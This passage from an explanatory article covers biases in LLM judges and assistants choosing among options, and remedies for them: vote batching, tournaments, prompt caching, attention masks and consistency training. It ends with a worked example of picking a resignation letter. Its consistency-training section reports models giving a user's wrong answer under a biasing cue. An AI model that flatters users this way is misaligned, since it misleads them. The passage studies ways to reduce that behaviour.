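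Taking a majority vote over different batches varies which items are graded together, but the result settles on the model's usual verdict in a batch, which can differ from its verdict on the item alone. Voting over fifteen batches removed only about a fifth of the disagreement with single-item grading.

*Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges* shows that shuffling and averaging can reliably find the best single item if it is far enough ahead, but can give the wrong answer about which of two groups is better on average. This happens because acceptance rates don't rise linearly with quality. Suppose both items in one group have log-odds of acceptance of 1, while the two items in another have log-odds of 3 and −1. The groups have the same average quality on that scale, but the judge accepts 73% of the first and 61% of the second. More repetitions would make this difference look more certain,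 not remove it.

This is an error only if the goal is to measure quality on the log-odds scale. Someone who wants to know how many items the judge accepts can use the averages as they are. For comparing quality, the paper recommends fitting a statistical model that includes each item's quality, the judge's previous verdicts and the judge's strictness in each batch. For finding the best item, it recommends a balanced set of orderings, in which each item appears equally often in every position and directly after every other item. Balancing the orderings can improve the choice without extra calls, but the number of orderings must be a multiple of the number of items.

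### Tournaments instead of one opponent

If an evaluator ranks chatbots by their win rate against one baseline, the order depends on the baseline. Xu and colleagues measured this on AlpacaEval and replaced the single baseline with a round-robin tournament, in which every chatbot faces every other. They then fitted a strength to each chatbot with the Bradley–Terry model, which is Luce's rule for pairs. The table compares the resulting rankings of 20 chatbots with one based on people's votes, using two measures of correlation. The last column, calculated from the Kendall correlation, shows how many of the 190 pairs are in the opposite order to the human ranking.

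| Method | Spearman correlation | Kendall correlation | Pairs in the opposite order |
|---|---|---|---|
| One baseline | 81.4% | 63.2% | 35 |
| Round robin | 85.4% | 68.4% | 30 |
| One baseline, corrected for length | 95.0% | 82.1% | 17 |
| Round robin, corrected for length | 96.4% | 86.3% | 13 |

The tournament improves the ranking, but correcting for the judge's preference for long answers improves it much more. An evaluator who can make only one change should therefore correct for length.

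Adding one chatbot to a round robin of 20 takes 20 new match-ups, compared with one when there is a single baseline. Xu and colleagues reduce the number with a method modelled on Swiss-system chess tournaments, where players meet opponents of similar strength. Each result narrows the newcomer's likely place in the ranking and determines its next opponent. The method places a newcomer among 20 chatbots in about five match-ups, and its rankings were nearly as good as those from a full round robin.

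In both kinds of tournament, the ranking still depends on which chatbots enter. A company that enters several versions of one chatbot changes every other entrant's record. When the judge's preferences don't follow Luce's rule, this can reverse the order of two rivals, as the copied response did in the example from Procaccia and colleagues. Evaluators therefore also need a rule about which chatbots may enter, or a way to give near-copies less weight.

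### Building independence in

The usual objection to grading one item per prompt is that the model has to read the same instructions every time, but many providers now store a repeated opening and charge less for reusing it. Xie and Alanwar give a formula for the cost per item. If the instructions have $S$ tokens, the item has $L$, and stored tokens cost a fraction $c$ of the normal price, an item graded alone costs as much as

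$$cS + L$$

normal input tokens. Suppose the instructions have 2,000 tokens, each item has 100, and stored tokens cost a tenth of the normal price.

| Method | Cost per item, in normal input tokens |
|---|---|
| One item per prompt, nothing stored | 2,100 |
| One item per prompt, instructions stored | 300 |
| 25 items per prompt, nothing stored | 180 |
| 25 items per prompt, instructions stored | 108 |

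Storing the instructions removes most of the extra cost of grading items alone. These figures exclude the text the model writes and the one-off charge for storing the instructions. To get the saving, the shared text must come before the item and meet the provider's minimum length, which ranges from 512 to 4,096 tokens depending on the model. On a developer's own computers, reusing the instructions costs almost nothing.

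A developer who controls the model's software can instead keep all the options in one prompt and use an attention mask to block the connections between them, so that each option's tokens draw only on the shared question and that option. Amit (2026), in *Permutation-Robust Decision Modeling with Candidate-Independent Block-Causal Attention*, trained three small models with and without such a mask and measured how often reordering the options changed the answer.

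| Model | Accuracy without mask | Accuracy with mask | Answers changed by reordering, without mask | Answers changed by reordering, with mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 84.4% | 84.7% | 8.3% | 0.1% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 81.8% | 85.0% | 18.2% | 1.2% |
| Qwen3 4B | 91.1% | 92.2% | 7.2% | 0.7% |

The mask alone isn't enough, because a model also uses the position of each token in the prompt. Amit therefore restarts the position count for every option. On Gemma, 3.8% of answers still changed when the mask was used without this step. *One Pass, Any Order* (2026) and *Decision-Native Recommendation with Large Language Models* (2026) describe similar masks for recommending products.

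Amit tested reordering options rather than adding them, but Amit's design also makes the model follow Luce's rule, as Kev-4B does. Adding an option therefore can't change the odds between the others, even when the new option duplicates one of them and should take probability only from that one.

The masked models lost no accuracy on the main test, whereas asking separate questions lowered Jev's accuracy by 8.7 points. This is possibly because Amit trained the models to score the correct option above the others, while nothing indicates that Jev's yes-or-no scores were meant for ranking labels. If so, part of Jev's loss came from scores that weren't comparable, and training could recover it. But the unmasked models still did better on some decisions with many options, and Amit trained each version only once. A mask removes information the model needs when the right answer depends on an explicit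 comparison.

### Training a model to ignore a cue

Developers can also use *consistency training*, which teaches a model to give the same answer with and without a biasing cue. The model first answers a plain question. Developers then add a cue, such as a user's remark that they like answer A, and train the model to repeat its original answer. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) tests this on models including Gemini 2.5 Flash. It also tests training the model's internal activations to match those for the plain question. Both methods made the models less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer, without lowering accuracy on a standard knowledge test.

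The side effects of training depend on how it is done. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (Han, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2026) compared training on stored answers with training on answers that the model writes as it learns. The models originally gave the user's wrong answer 15.4% of the time. Training on stored answers lowered this to 11.2%, and training on fresh answers lowered it to 8.1%. In one case, training on stored answers also lowered a mathematics test score by 28 points. Training on fresh answers largely avoided such losses.

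Both studies measured resistance using only wrong suggestions, so a model that ignored every suggestion would have scored perfectly. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) also tested correct suggestions in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*. They trained two small open models with four methods and tested them on questions the models got wrong without help, suggesting either the correct answer or another wrong one. Before training, the models followed each kind of suggestion more than half the time. After training, they followed both far less often, and the two rates fell by about the same amount.

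The training also made the models' resistance to a suggestion depend on where it appeared. During training, the suggestion always came before the question. One method removed 82% of the harmful effect when the suggestion came before the answer options but only 17% when it came after them, even though suggestions in the two positions had been about equally persuasive before training.

Some loss of responsiveness is unavoidable in such a test. The model didn't know the answer, and a bare "I believe the answer is B" gives no sign of whether it is correct, so the model had little basis for following only the correct suggestions. A better test would give the model something to evaluate, such as the source's track record or working it can check. Still, the result shows that resistance to wrong suggestions doesn't prove better judgement.

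Rewarding correct answers seems more promising than rewarding a model for keeping the same answer. Gupta and colleagues cite an experiment in which suggestions were right half the time and training always rewarded the correct answer. Those models kept their performance when the suggestion was right. All this work concerns suggested answers, so it doesn't show whether similar training would stop a decoy from changing a choice. Training against decoys would also need examples where the added option is a good reason to change.

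### Choosing the best of three drafts

Suppose a user gives an assistant three resignation letters and asks for the best one. A developer could combine several of these remedies as follows:

1. Fix the criterion, such as a letter that is clear, polite and safe to send, and set a minimum score for a letter worth sending.
2. Have the model assess and score each draft in a separate prompt.
3. Show it all three drafts with those assessments, in all six orders, and record its choice each time.
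4. If the comparison favours a different draft from the separate scores, ask for the reason. Add that reason to the separate prompts, without the other drafts, and score the drafts again.
5. Tell the user which draft is best, whether the comparison changed the verdict and why, and whether the draft is good enough to send.

The comparison includes all three drafts because comparing them in pairs would miss anything that draft C reveals about A and B. The procedure takes nine calls, or eleven if the model has to score two drafts again. That is reasonable for an important letter but too much for a birthday message, where one comparison in two orders would be enough.

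Suppose the minimum score is 7 out of 10, and drafts A, B and C score 7.8, 7.5 and 5.2 when the model sees each one alone. When it sees all three together, it picks B in five of the six possible orders, because C mentions that the boss is an old friend and B has a warmer tone. The developer's software then adds the fact that the boss is an old friend to the separate prompts, and the scores become 7.1 for A and 8.2 for B. The assistant can now recommend B and explain that it did so because the boss is an old friend.

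If A had stayed slightly ahead after this check, the stated reason wouldn't have explained the switch, and the assistant should say that A and B are about equally good and let the user choose by tone. If A had been far ahead, the assistant should recommend A, because an unexplained preference in the comparison is a poor reason to overrule a large difference.

In an ordinary chat, the assistant sees all three drafts together and can't assess each one separately unless the developer sets up separate calls. It can still state its criterion first and check whether its reason for preferring one draft would hold without the others.

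If no draft reaches the minimum, the assistant should say so before it names the best one. It might tell the user that draft B comes closest but doesn't give a leaving date, and offer to add one.
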